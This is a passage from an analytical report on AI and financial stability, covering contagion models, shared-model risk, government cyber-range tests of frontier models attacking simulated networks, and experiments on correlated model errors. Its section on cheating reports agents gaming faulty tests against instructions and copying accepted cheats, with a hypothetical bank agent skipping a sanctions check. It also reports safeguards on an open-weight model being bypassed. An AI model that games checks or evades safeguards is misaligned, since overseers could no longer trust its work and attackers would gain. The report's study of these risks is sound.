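If the borrower has defaulted, the last term is 1. A lender defaults in turn when its losses from all such loans exceed 94 per cent of its capital. If the $200 billion bank has $27 billion in capital, it defaults once these losses exceed about $25 billion.

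Leytes ran the model 150 times, starting from vendors in three tiers of "criticality", a score for each vendor's importance. The average results were:

| Tier of first vendor | Peak vendors infected | Peak banks impaired | Banks in default | Loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | 1,612 |
| Middle | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | 194 |
| Low | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Losses vary widely between runs that start with a top-tier vendor. In a separate set of 20 runs starting with a single top vendor, the 95th percentile loss was $3.1 trillion, nearly twice the mean.

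Mean losses are about 8.3 times as high in the top tier as in the middle one, although criticality is only 3.1 times as high. Leytes concludes that supervisors cannot rely on a simple score, because the most critical vendors serve more of the giant banks, whose defaults spread further. In the table, the top tier has 1.8 times as many impaired banks as the middle tier, but 5.8 times as many defaults. Most of the extra loss therefore comes from the third step, in which lenders lose money on a bank whose AI has gone wrong before that bank has missed a payment. Under this rule, a bank that had lent $20 billion to a half-impaired borrower would lose $5.5 billion. Real lenders might worry about such a borrower, but they would not normally write off more than a quarter of the loan because the borrower's fraud screening had stopped working.

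The comparison with 3.1 also depends on the scale of an invented score. If Leytes had squared every vendor's criticality, the order of the vendors would be the same, but criticality would differ by a factor of about 9.6 between the tiers, and losses would seem to rise more slowly than criticality. The less surprising finding, that an attack on a vendor with many large customers does far more damage than an attack on a minor one, still holds.

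Leytes simulated patching delays from a quarter of the usual length to three times it, and found that each further increase raised the number of impaired banks and the size of extreme losses by more than the last. With the delay doubled, an attack on a top vendor impairs 152 banks instead of 128 and costs about 45 per cent more. The direction of the effect is plausible, but Leytes did only eight runs at each setting, so the estimate of extreme losses depends on one or two bad runs.

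The weakest assumption is in the first step, where one vendor can infect another merely because they share a customer. A company that screens payments and a company that scores loans may both work for the same bank without sharing any code, passwords or network connections. Leytes lists this assumption among the threats to the study's validity. It matters a great deal because the average vendor shares a bank with about 41 others. An infected vendor infects about four others on its first day and, by Leytes's formula, almost 23 before it recovers. Even if every infected vendor recovered after one day, each would still infect about four others, so faster patching can limit an outbreak in this model but can't prevent one. Running the model with α set to zero would show how much of the damage comes from shared customers alone.

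Leytes also trained a classifier to pick out, before any attack, the vendors that would cause a cascade. It scored 0.817 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.805 for the best standard method. But the cascades it learned to predict appear to come from a formula and not from the simulated banks:

log-odds of a cascade = −2.6 + 3.4 × severity + 0.045 × criticality + 0.021 × patch delay

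The classifier receives all three of these quantities as inputs, so it has mostly learned a rule that Leytes wrote, and that rule contains no banks or loans. Leytes acknowledges that using labels from the simulator inflates the score. The score is not evidence that a supervisor could spot a dangerous vendor in practice.

### Many agents on one model

The third model is purely mathematical. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyze what happens when many AI agents run on the same underlying model. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board but write in a personal capacity. This Lee is not the one who worked on the pre-mortem. Their central result is that when agents share a model, a minimum level of risk remains no matter how many agents are added.

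Suppose many agents share one model, and each makes small, unrelated mistakes that cost £2 a month on average. There is also a 1 per cent chance each month that the model fails, which costs a further £100 per agent. The expected loss is £3 per agent per month. With 10,000 agents, the small mistakes average out to very close to £2 per agent every month. The loss from a model failure does not average out, however many agents there are, because a failure hits all of them at once.

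Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few months. For the worst 5 per cent of months, as the number of agents grows, it approaches

(100 × 0.01) / 0.05 + 2 = £22 per agent

The model fails in one in five of those worst months, at a cost of £102, and the rest cost about £2, so the average is about £22. If each agent instead ran on its own model, with the same 1 per cent chance of failing independently of the others, the expected loss would still be £3. But about 100 of 10,000 agents would fail every month, so even the worst months would cost little more than £3 per agent. Sharing one model therefore raises the average loss in the worst months from about £3 to about £22 per agent.

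Using more models reduces the expected shortfall only if there are many of them. If the agents divide equally between two models that fail independently, the expected shortfall is still £22, because failures are half as large but twice as frequent, and they all still fall within the worst 5 per cent of months. It stays the same with up to five models and drops to about £9 with 20. A bank regulator who persuaded the industry to use two AI suppliers instead of one would make a total failure much rarer without reducing the expected shortfall.

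Nagaraj and Lee show that even agents with entirely separate models can create a common risk if they copy each other more under stress. In the simplest version, each agent adds to its own error a fraction λ of the average error, which multiplies the total error by 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.2 on a calm day, errors grow by a quarter. If λ rises to 0.8 in a panic, errors grow fivefold for all agents at once.

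Nagaraj and Lee model spread from agent to agent separately, as a percolation process. Suppose each agent is linked to c others on average, and a compromised agent passes the compromise along each link with probability q. Each compromised agent then compromises about β = c × q more. If β is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and the average chain reaches 1/(1 − β) agents before it dies out. If β is above 1, the compromise can spread to a large part of the system.

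The size of outbreaks changes abruptly at the threshold. With 12 links per agent and a 15 per cent chance of transmission, β is 1.8, and by the standard formula for a random network, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 73 per cent of the agents. With half the links, β is 0.9 and an outbreak reaches 10 agents on average, however many thousands there are. Segmentation that removes half the links can therefore be very effective against a compromise that passes from agent to agent, but much less so against a failure of the shared model, which reaches every agent directly.

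Agents can also spread problems by persuasion, when one gives another a convincing but false reason to do something harmful. Nagaraj and Lee show that, under certain conditions, this adds to the spread through technical links. If each agent in the second example can also send messages to four others, and each message has a 5 per cent chance of persuading its recipient, β rises from 0.9 to 1.1 and crosses the threshold. A security team that counted only the technical links would wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

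Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and leave measuring the real values to others. Their percolation model also assumes that any two agents are equally likely to be linked. In payment networks, however, a few large banks have far more links than the rest, and networks with such hubs can sustain an outbreak at a lower average number of links. If AI agents in finance come to be connected in the same way, the simple threshold will understate the risk of an outbreak.

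They also argue that only prevention, not monitoring, can lower the risk of irreversible harm. This follows quite directly from their assumption that a reviewer cannot intercept an irreversible action. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that sends a final payment within a second, but poor for one that must wait for a person to approve large transfers.

### From fragility to likelihood

Simulations are most reliable when they compare one structure with another. If Eisenbach and colleagues set their reserve threshold too high, they count too many banks as impaired and overstate the effects of both a one-day and a five-day attack, but the five-day attack is still worse. Their conclusions that the largest payment banks matter most, and that a shared provider can do more damage than a single bank, are therefore more reliable than their percentages. The Finnish simulations also support the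 conclusion about shared providers, even though they showed almost no contagion.

Estimating the chance of a crisis is much harder, because there has never been a systemic cyber event in American finance from which to estimate it. In their 2025 article, Eisenbach and colleagues leave the probability of an attack out altogether. Baker and Lee (2026), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, go further. Lee, who did work on the pre-mortem, and Baker built an index of the form

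vulnerability = A × Σ (T × F), summed over firms

A is a forecast of attacks across the US economy, T is a forecast of incidents at each firm, and F is the damage to the financial system if that firm fails. In one version, F comes from the pre-mortem's simulation of missing payments, and the five largest payment banks account for most of the vulnerability. In a separate index for technology suppliers, Microsoft accounts for more than half.

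The index can be read roughly as an expected loss, but most of the incidents behind T are much smaller than the one F describes. Banks suffer many break-ins that never interrupt a payment, and the frequency of these is a poor guide to how often an attack will stop payments at one of the five largest banks for a day. The incident data also end in 2024, so they predate the AI models that prompted the official warnings of 2026.

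If those warnings are right, AI mainly raises A and T, by making attacks more frequent and more successful. It affects F much less, because F depends on who pays whom. Suppose AI makes a day-long stoppage at a top-five bank ten times as likely. The expected damage would also rise tenfold, but a simulation of that stoppage would still give 38 per cent.

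## Tests of what AI can do in attack and defence

How likely AI is to cause such a stoppage depends partly on what AI models can do to a network. Researchers measure this by letting models attack simulated networks. The newest models can take over a small company's simulated network without human help for a few hundred dollars. But nobody was defending those networks, so the results are weaker evidence of what the models could do to a bank's network.

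### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover the initial break-in.

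Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34 per cent of the steps on average, or about 11, according to the European Systemic Risk Board. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April and became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported. By May, a later version of the same model had finished six of ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

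Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent will succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and in six or more about as often. The two versions of Mythos Preview might therefore be equally good, but the improvement since late 2025 is much too large to be luck.

The later version also finished three of ten attempts on "Cooling Tower", a simulated company with industrial equipment. The April version had got stuck in the company's ordinary office systems. This result is relevant to the risk that a failure at a utility could spread to banks, but nobody was defending the simulated network.

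AISI also gives models shorter tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then finds the longest task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, but the tasks are too easy to show by how much. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

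### A harder network, still without defenders

The Last Ones has no security staff and few of the protective tools companies normally use, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say in April whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

AISI spent the next months building harder networks. The hardest, "Zero Energy", imitates a company that does commercially sensitive research. It has strict controls on who can log in, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The builders left no deliberate route through the network, so a model could succeed only by finding one they did not know about. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's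 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardened cyber range. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve successes out of twelve is much firmer evidence than three out of ten. A model with a 75 per cent success rate would have about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

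The result weakens one of banks' protections against a flaw in shared software, which is that an attacker has to find a separate route through each bank's own network. Zero Energy tested a similar task. At the median price, twenty runs would cost less than $3,400, and an attacker could run them all at once. The Bank for International Settlements bulletin had estimated that a single attempt with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000, although its estimate was for attacks on different networks.

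Several features of the test made the attack easier than it should have been. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, though they still had no passwords. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. AISI also disabled the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. On the other hand, real networks contain old and forgotten equipment that Zero Energy did not have. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some share of British company networks on their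 own, but he warns against reading the test as proof that they could beat a capable security team.

Zero Energy's lack of a security team matters most for a bank. Its machines had automated protection, but nobody was there to investigate an alert, disconnect a machine or change a password. Suppose an intruder at a bank has to take 20 actions, and staff have a 5 per cent chance of noticing each one. The chance that they miss all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so they would stop nearly two attacks in three. An attacker who tried 20 banks would still succeed at about seven on average, unless the first bank to notice warned the others in time.

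One outside evaluation suggests that models are improving faster at finding and exploiting flaws than at evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model 100 per cent for finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52 per cent for evading detection, compared with 51 per cent. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This suggests that good monitoring still helps, although basic monitoring may not. When AISI let AI agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity.

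Stopping a bank's payments for a day would also require more than control of a network. The models' goal in Zero Energy was to control the Windows machines in the research department. An attacker trying to stop payments would also have to reach the payment software, which may run on quite different machines, and keep the bank from switching to its backups. The test makes the day-long stoppage that Eisenbach and colleagues modelled more plausible, but it doesn't measure how likely one is.

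### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The European Systemic Risk Board wrote in July that a significant proportion of the flaws such models found were of high or critical severity, but that data on their real-world use were limited.

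There is much less public evidence on how many of the 10,000 findings were genuine and how many have since been fixed. The sixfold rise in Firefox's monthly security fixes suggests that many findings in that browser were real, because its developers were unlikely to write fixes for flaws that did not exist. But Firefox has a large professional security team. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program might take months to check 50 reports, and hundreds of banks may be running that program.

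A contest can measure AI's success rate because its organisers know where the flaws are. The US defence research agency DARPA planted 70 flaws in software for the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The seven finalists' AI systems together found 54 (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent), at only $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. A year earlier, the competing systems had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws. AI achieved the 2025 results even before the models of 2026, but the final did not test whether anyone could install the repairs in a working bank without breaking something.

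### How far open-weight models trail

Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview because it kept the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, so the developer cannot watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model after release. Users can often remove its safeguards too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

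In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, AISI had put the lag between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The size of the lag depends on the test, so these estimates do not show that it grew between July and October. AISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short tasks but by nearly seven on The Last Ones.

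Fasano and colleagues put GLM-5.3 closer to the frontier than Epoch's index does. They write that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", about five months after Anthropic announced it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so a lag of six to seven months would put it level with models from January or February, before the Mythos Preview announcement. Both assessments could be right if GLM-5.3 builds exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview but does worse on the other tasks in Epoch's index. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open-weight models as dangerous, but others can more easily check its more specific finding that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

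Six months covers two of the customary 90-day disclosure periods. A bank that installs patches promptly could use that time well, but one with the six-month patch backlog described earlier would get almost no benefit. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the others, but an attacker looking for easy targets could afford to run it against many companies.

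Even Firefox users who install updates promptly can be exposed, because Mozilla, the browser's maker, publishes the code of some security fixes before it sends users the finished update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build exploits for six recent Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A user who merely opened a malicious web page could have lost files and saved passwords. This is a measured case of the "unpatchable time window" that the European Systemic Risk Board described, and a fairly extreme one, since users had no update to install. Mozilla could narrow the window by publishing the code later or shipping the update sooner, but a bank can do neither for software it buys from someone else.

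### Who gains more

The European Systemic Risk Board expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term. It thinks both sides will get better tools but defenders will take longer to benefit from them. A bank has to test each change and wait for suppliers that may be slow to adopt AI themselves. Some of its old systems may be very hard to secure because their designers gave little thought to attacks.

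The Board expects the defensive uses of AI to outweigh the offensive ones in the longer term, based on what it says happened with earlier technologies, but it doesn't say when. In July 2026, the Bank of England treated the balance as unclear. AI developers and other companies were more hopeful in a letter that August. They predicted more numerous and more complicated attacks in the months ahead, but also described a "defenders' window" in which decisive action could make the digital world much safer, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic would sell many of the tools for such action.

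These positions differ mostly about timing, which depends on who finds each flaw first. Suppose a widely used program has 200 serious flaws, and defenders with early access to a new model find half of them before attackers get a similar model. After that, each side is equally likely to find any remaining flaw first. On average, defenders then find 150 of the 200 first and attackers find 50, but attackers may need only one. Defenders also have to get their 150 fixes installed before attackers work out the flaws from the patches. The long-term case for defence is that old flaws eventually become scarce, but this holds only if programmers, and the AI models that now write much of their code, add new flaws more slowly than defenders remove them.

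The measured gains for defenders are real but cover only part of their work. In addition to the DARPA results, every model that AISI tried on its own systems found something worth patching, so defenders do not need the most advanced model to benefit. The British government has also tried frontier models in its own cyber defence, and its account, *When AI leaves the lab*, cautions that a high benchmark score does not necessarily carry over to real use. High scores on attack tests may not carry over either.

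All of these gains are in finding flaws and writing fixes. Most of the delay at banks comes later, when they test and install the fixes, and none of these AI tests measured an improvement in those steps. For banks, the evidence therefore fits the Board's short-term pessimism better than the developers' optimism. A software maker that can update all its users automatically may benefit on balance much sooner.

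### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

Two banks with no supplier in common still depend on the same cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. They must use the same method to exchange secure messages, so a weakness in a widely used method would affect almost every institution at once.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, they had each found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always been there, according to the statement quoted in DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027*. The companies had told the US government first. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and Libnanews' *Encryption* notes that outsiders cannot tell from the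 statement which services are affected.

The companies said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST. These are newer methods, based on different mathematics and designed to withstand future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. According to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, the US National Security Agency and two other government bodies similarly judged that recent advances in AI do not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat to cryptography.

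Separately, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened the signature scheme HAWK and improved attacks on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. But HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers, so the result shows that post-quantum methods are not necessarily safe.

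Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the NIST standards by the end of June 2027, and their critical systems sooner. They had expected this to take several more years. The new date does not bind anyone else. Officials in the United States and Britain had set a goal of the start of 2031, and the National Security Agency is now urging organisations to move faster.

An attacker might use the weakness to read a bank's old secrets. The agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and no upgrade can protect what they have already copied. Forgery would be worse for financial stability. When a bank tells a settlement system to pay £50 million, the system checks a digital signature to make sure the instruction is genuine. If attackers could forge signatures, the system would have to stop accepting instructions or confirm each one some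 other way, which would delay payments for every bank that used it at the same time. Nothing in the companies' statement indicates that anyone can do this today.

The usual defences would not help much. Segmenting a network does little if the same weak method protects every part of it, and buying from two suppliers is no use if both follow the same standard. Replacing a method also takes longer than patching a program, because both ends of every connection have to change. If a bank finishes in 2027 but its settlement system finishes in 2031, the bank must keep using the old method for its most important payments until 2031.

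Two companies found these weaknesses separately within months of each other, so others may well find them too. If open-weight models trailed the unreleased ones by the six to seven months that Epoch measured, anyone could have a model of similar ability by about the middle of 2027. This is a rough guess because Epoch compared released models and looked at hacking tasks more generally. That date would be close to the two companies' own deadline and more than three years before the official one.

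## Experiments on whether AI systems fail together

Banks with different suppliers still share cryptographic standards, and their AI models may also be similar. If one bank screens payments with a model from OpenAI and another uses a model from Google, an outage at OpenAI would normally leave the second bank's screening running. But if both models were trained on much of the same text, the same forged invoice might get past both.

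In Nagaraj and Lee's calculation, spreading agents over 20 models cut the average loss in the worst months because the models failed independently. Experiments with real models, however, show that their mistakes overlap a good deal, and that using models from different developers removes only part of the overlap.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. It used only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Among 349 models tested on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models tested on a second set of 14,042 questions, the average was 60 per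 cent, compared with 33 per cent at random.

Random picking is a low bar, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would be drawn to them too. Forecasting allows a comparison with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally good and their errors have correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

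n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The three models are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, in which ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

Kim and colleagues also looked at what makes two models more likely to agree on wrong answers. In the first set, models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. Models of similar size also agreed more. In the second set, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. By their regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. In the first set, the same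 difference in accuracy added only about 5 points, less than a shared company did. Banks will mostly want accurate models, which are also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. A bank that bought both could almost never have caught these shared errors by comparing the models' answers.

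Using different models still helps compared with everyone using the same one. Kim and colleagues simulated employers filling the same job, each interviewing the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If all the employers used one model, three-quarters of applicants would get no interviews. When 20 employers chose models at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got none, though some of them were presumably unsuitable. If each employer had ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent would have got none. Borrowers could similarly be rejected by every lender they apply to if those lenders use models to screen applications.

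### When every model is wrong

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 newer models from 21 providers. In a smaller group of 15, the average correlation of errors on easier tests was 0.53 within a developer's family and 0.46 between families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38, so changing developer reduced the correlation only slightly.

Chen argues that such correlations are the wrong thing to measure, because they describe pairs and cannot reveal how often a whole group fails together. In Chen's simplest model, a share π of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability α. All m models then fail with probability

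π + (1 − π) × α^m

If π is 5 per cent and α is 20 per cent, one model fails on 24 per cent of questions, two models both fail on 8.8 per cent, and three all fail on 5.8 per cent. Adding more models lowers the share of questions on which all of them fail, but never below 5 per cent.

The real models behaved somewhat like this. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths questions, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, and a few of those questions may have had a wrong answer key. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, but when the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, every model got the same 10 wrong. A bank's model seldom gets a list of options that includes the right answer, so multiple-choice tests may understate joint failure in real work.

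Models can all fail without making the same error. Sixty-seven models could give 67 different wrong answers to an open question, but models that must either pass or block a payment can be wrong in only one way. Wrong answers were also limited to a few options in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions.

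### Weaknesses that carry over

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that models from different vendors are still exposed to evasions that transfer from one model to another, and to poisoned public data that several developers use for training. It gives no transfer rate for products that banks use, but the rate need not be high to matter. If an evasion that works on one bank's model has a 30% chance of fooling each other model, an attacker who tries it on ten more can expect to fool about three.

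This kind of weakness is also slower to fix than a flaw in shared software, because if models from five developers have it, each has to find its own remedy. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this industry group, which advises the Bank, said in February that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could cause correlated failures at different firms even where the underlying models differ.

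### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program and run it against a set of tests, one of which was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were told not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Agents cheated, for example, by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

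Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then gave agents in teams a file of their teammates' earlier work, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents whose file contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose file contained only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unmarked cheat, compared with 82 per cent who copied an accepted one.

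Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. The planted cheater's six neighbours made up only about 3 per cent of the agents that were free to choose, so most of the first 11 per cent probably began cheating without seeing another agent cheat. Some may have cheated because honest work kept failing. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the file was empty.

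On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Nagaraj and Lee's threshold implies that a cheat keeps spreading among agents with six neighbours only if each neighbour copies it with a probability above roughly one in six. That probability seems to have been above the threshold on the first problem and far below it on the second, which suggests that contagion depends heavily on the task.

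Whether bad behaviour spreads also depends on the model. The 94 per cent and the network results come from a single OpenAI model, which ran about 80 per cent of all the agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that bad behaviour can spread among copies of one model, but weaker evidence that it would spread through a mixed group.

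Cheating on a task spreads differently from a security breach. In these experiments, without any break-in, the agents read a file they were supposed to read, which showed them how to cheat and suggested that cheating was acceptable. A breach spreads through stolen passwords, network connections and software flaws, and it can take over an agent that would never have copied a cheat. Patches and network segmentation help against a breach, but they don't stop agents from copying a bad example in a file they need for their work.

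If a bank's agents share a log of how they cleared blocked payments, and one entry shows that leaving a field blank skips the sanctions check, the practice could spread through the bank overnight. Agents at other banks would not see the log unless, for example, a supplier pooled its customers' logs to help its agents learn. An attacker who could write to a pooled log could plant the first bad example, which would be a security breach.

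### Agents that trade, lend and withdraw deposits

Traders can all sell at once because they copy each other or because they react in the same way to the same news. AI agents may be less likely than people to copy each other. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which AI agents followed the crowd against their own information in at most 9 per cent of cases, compared with about 20 per cent for human professionals. They add that nobody has tested this under market stress.

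*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that agents react alike. The study gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of each model's trading that did not respond to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. This part was more similar among more capable models. Sharing a developer made no significant difference, but seven models yield only 21 overlapping pairs, so the study could have missed a small effect. Averaging over many models could cut the variance of this part by about half, from 0.021 to about 0.010, but no further.

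Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which AI agents traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI agents took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. In a second version, every AI agent read eight comments each round, all claiming the asset was worth 25 to 30 per cent less than its displayed value. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

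That comparison puts the AI agents at a disadvantage, because random traders can't read the comments and so can't be fooled by them. Human traders might have believed the comments too. Still, the experiment shows how a forged story could move a market through AI agents, and the same false comments misled three models from two companies.

Experiments with bank deposits are closer to what bank supervisors worry about, which is many depositors withdrawing at once. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, gave 15 AI depositors 12 rounds in which to keep their money in a bank or withdraw it. The bank could survive if enough of them left their money in, but it had to sell assets at a discount once its cash ran out. It failed in 27 of 35 trials. In a similar game, eight lenders chose whether to renew a company's loans, and the company failed in 29 of 35 trials.

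These figures are weak evidence of how often real banks would fail, because Fu and colleagues deliberately set the game near the point where it could go either way and had no human players for comparison. Each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and the computer used it to decide at random whether the agent withdrew. An agent that reported 5 per cent every round would have a 46 per cent chance of having withdrawn by the end. The design therefore caused some of the withdrawals, but the agents also became more inclined to withdraw as the game went on, with the average reported probability rising towards 53 per cent.

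The bank failed in all five runs with four of the seven models, but survived every run with a DeepSeek model. The same DeepSeek model lost all five of its runs in the lending game, so a supervisor could not assume that it was stable in general. Every run used copies of a single model, so nobody yet knows whether a mixture of models would have done better. The bank's failure rate fell from 77 to 26 per cent, without any change of model, when depositors could form coalitions and commit early to leaving their money in.

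*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) found that better-connected depositors start runs sooner, but it used a language model to simulate human customers, so the result is less relevant to whether AI systems fail together. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found substantial differences in how model families trade, so models do not act alike in every market.

In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was mainly concerned with what could happen if AI agents at different institutions reacted in the same way to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Deposits and investments could then move faster than firms and regulators could respond, even if every agent worked as intended. The committee considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited at the time.

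The experiments support the Bank's reasoning but cannot be used to estimate how large the effect would be. They leave out most of what would slow a real sell-off, including trading halts and investors with different information. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends treating such simulations as a source of hypotheses. The Bank is now running its own simulations with the Bank for International Settlements, using AI agents as portfolio managers.

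### Which differences reduce joint failure

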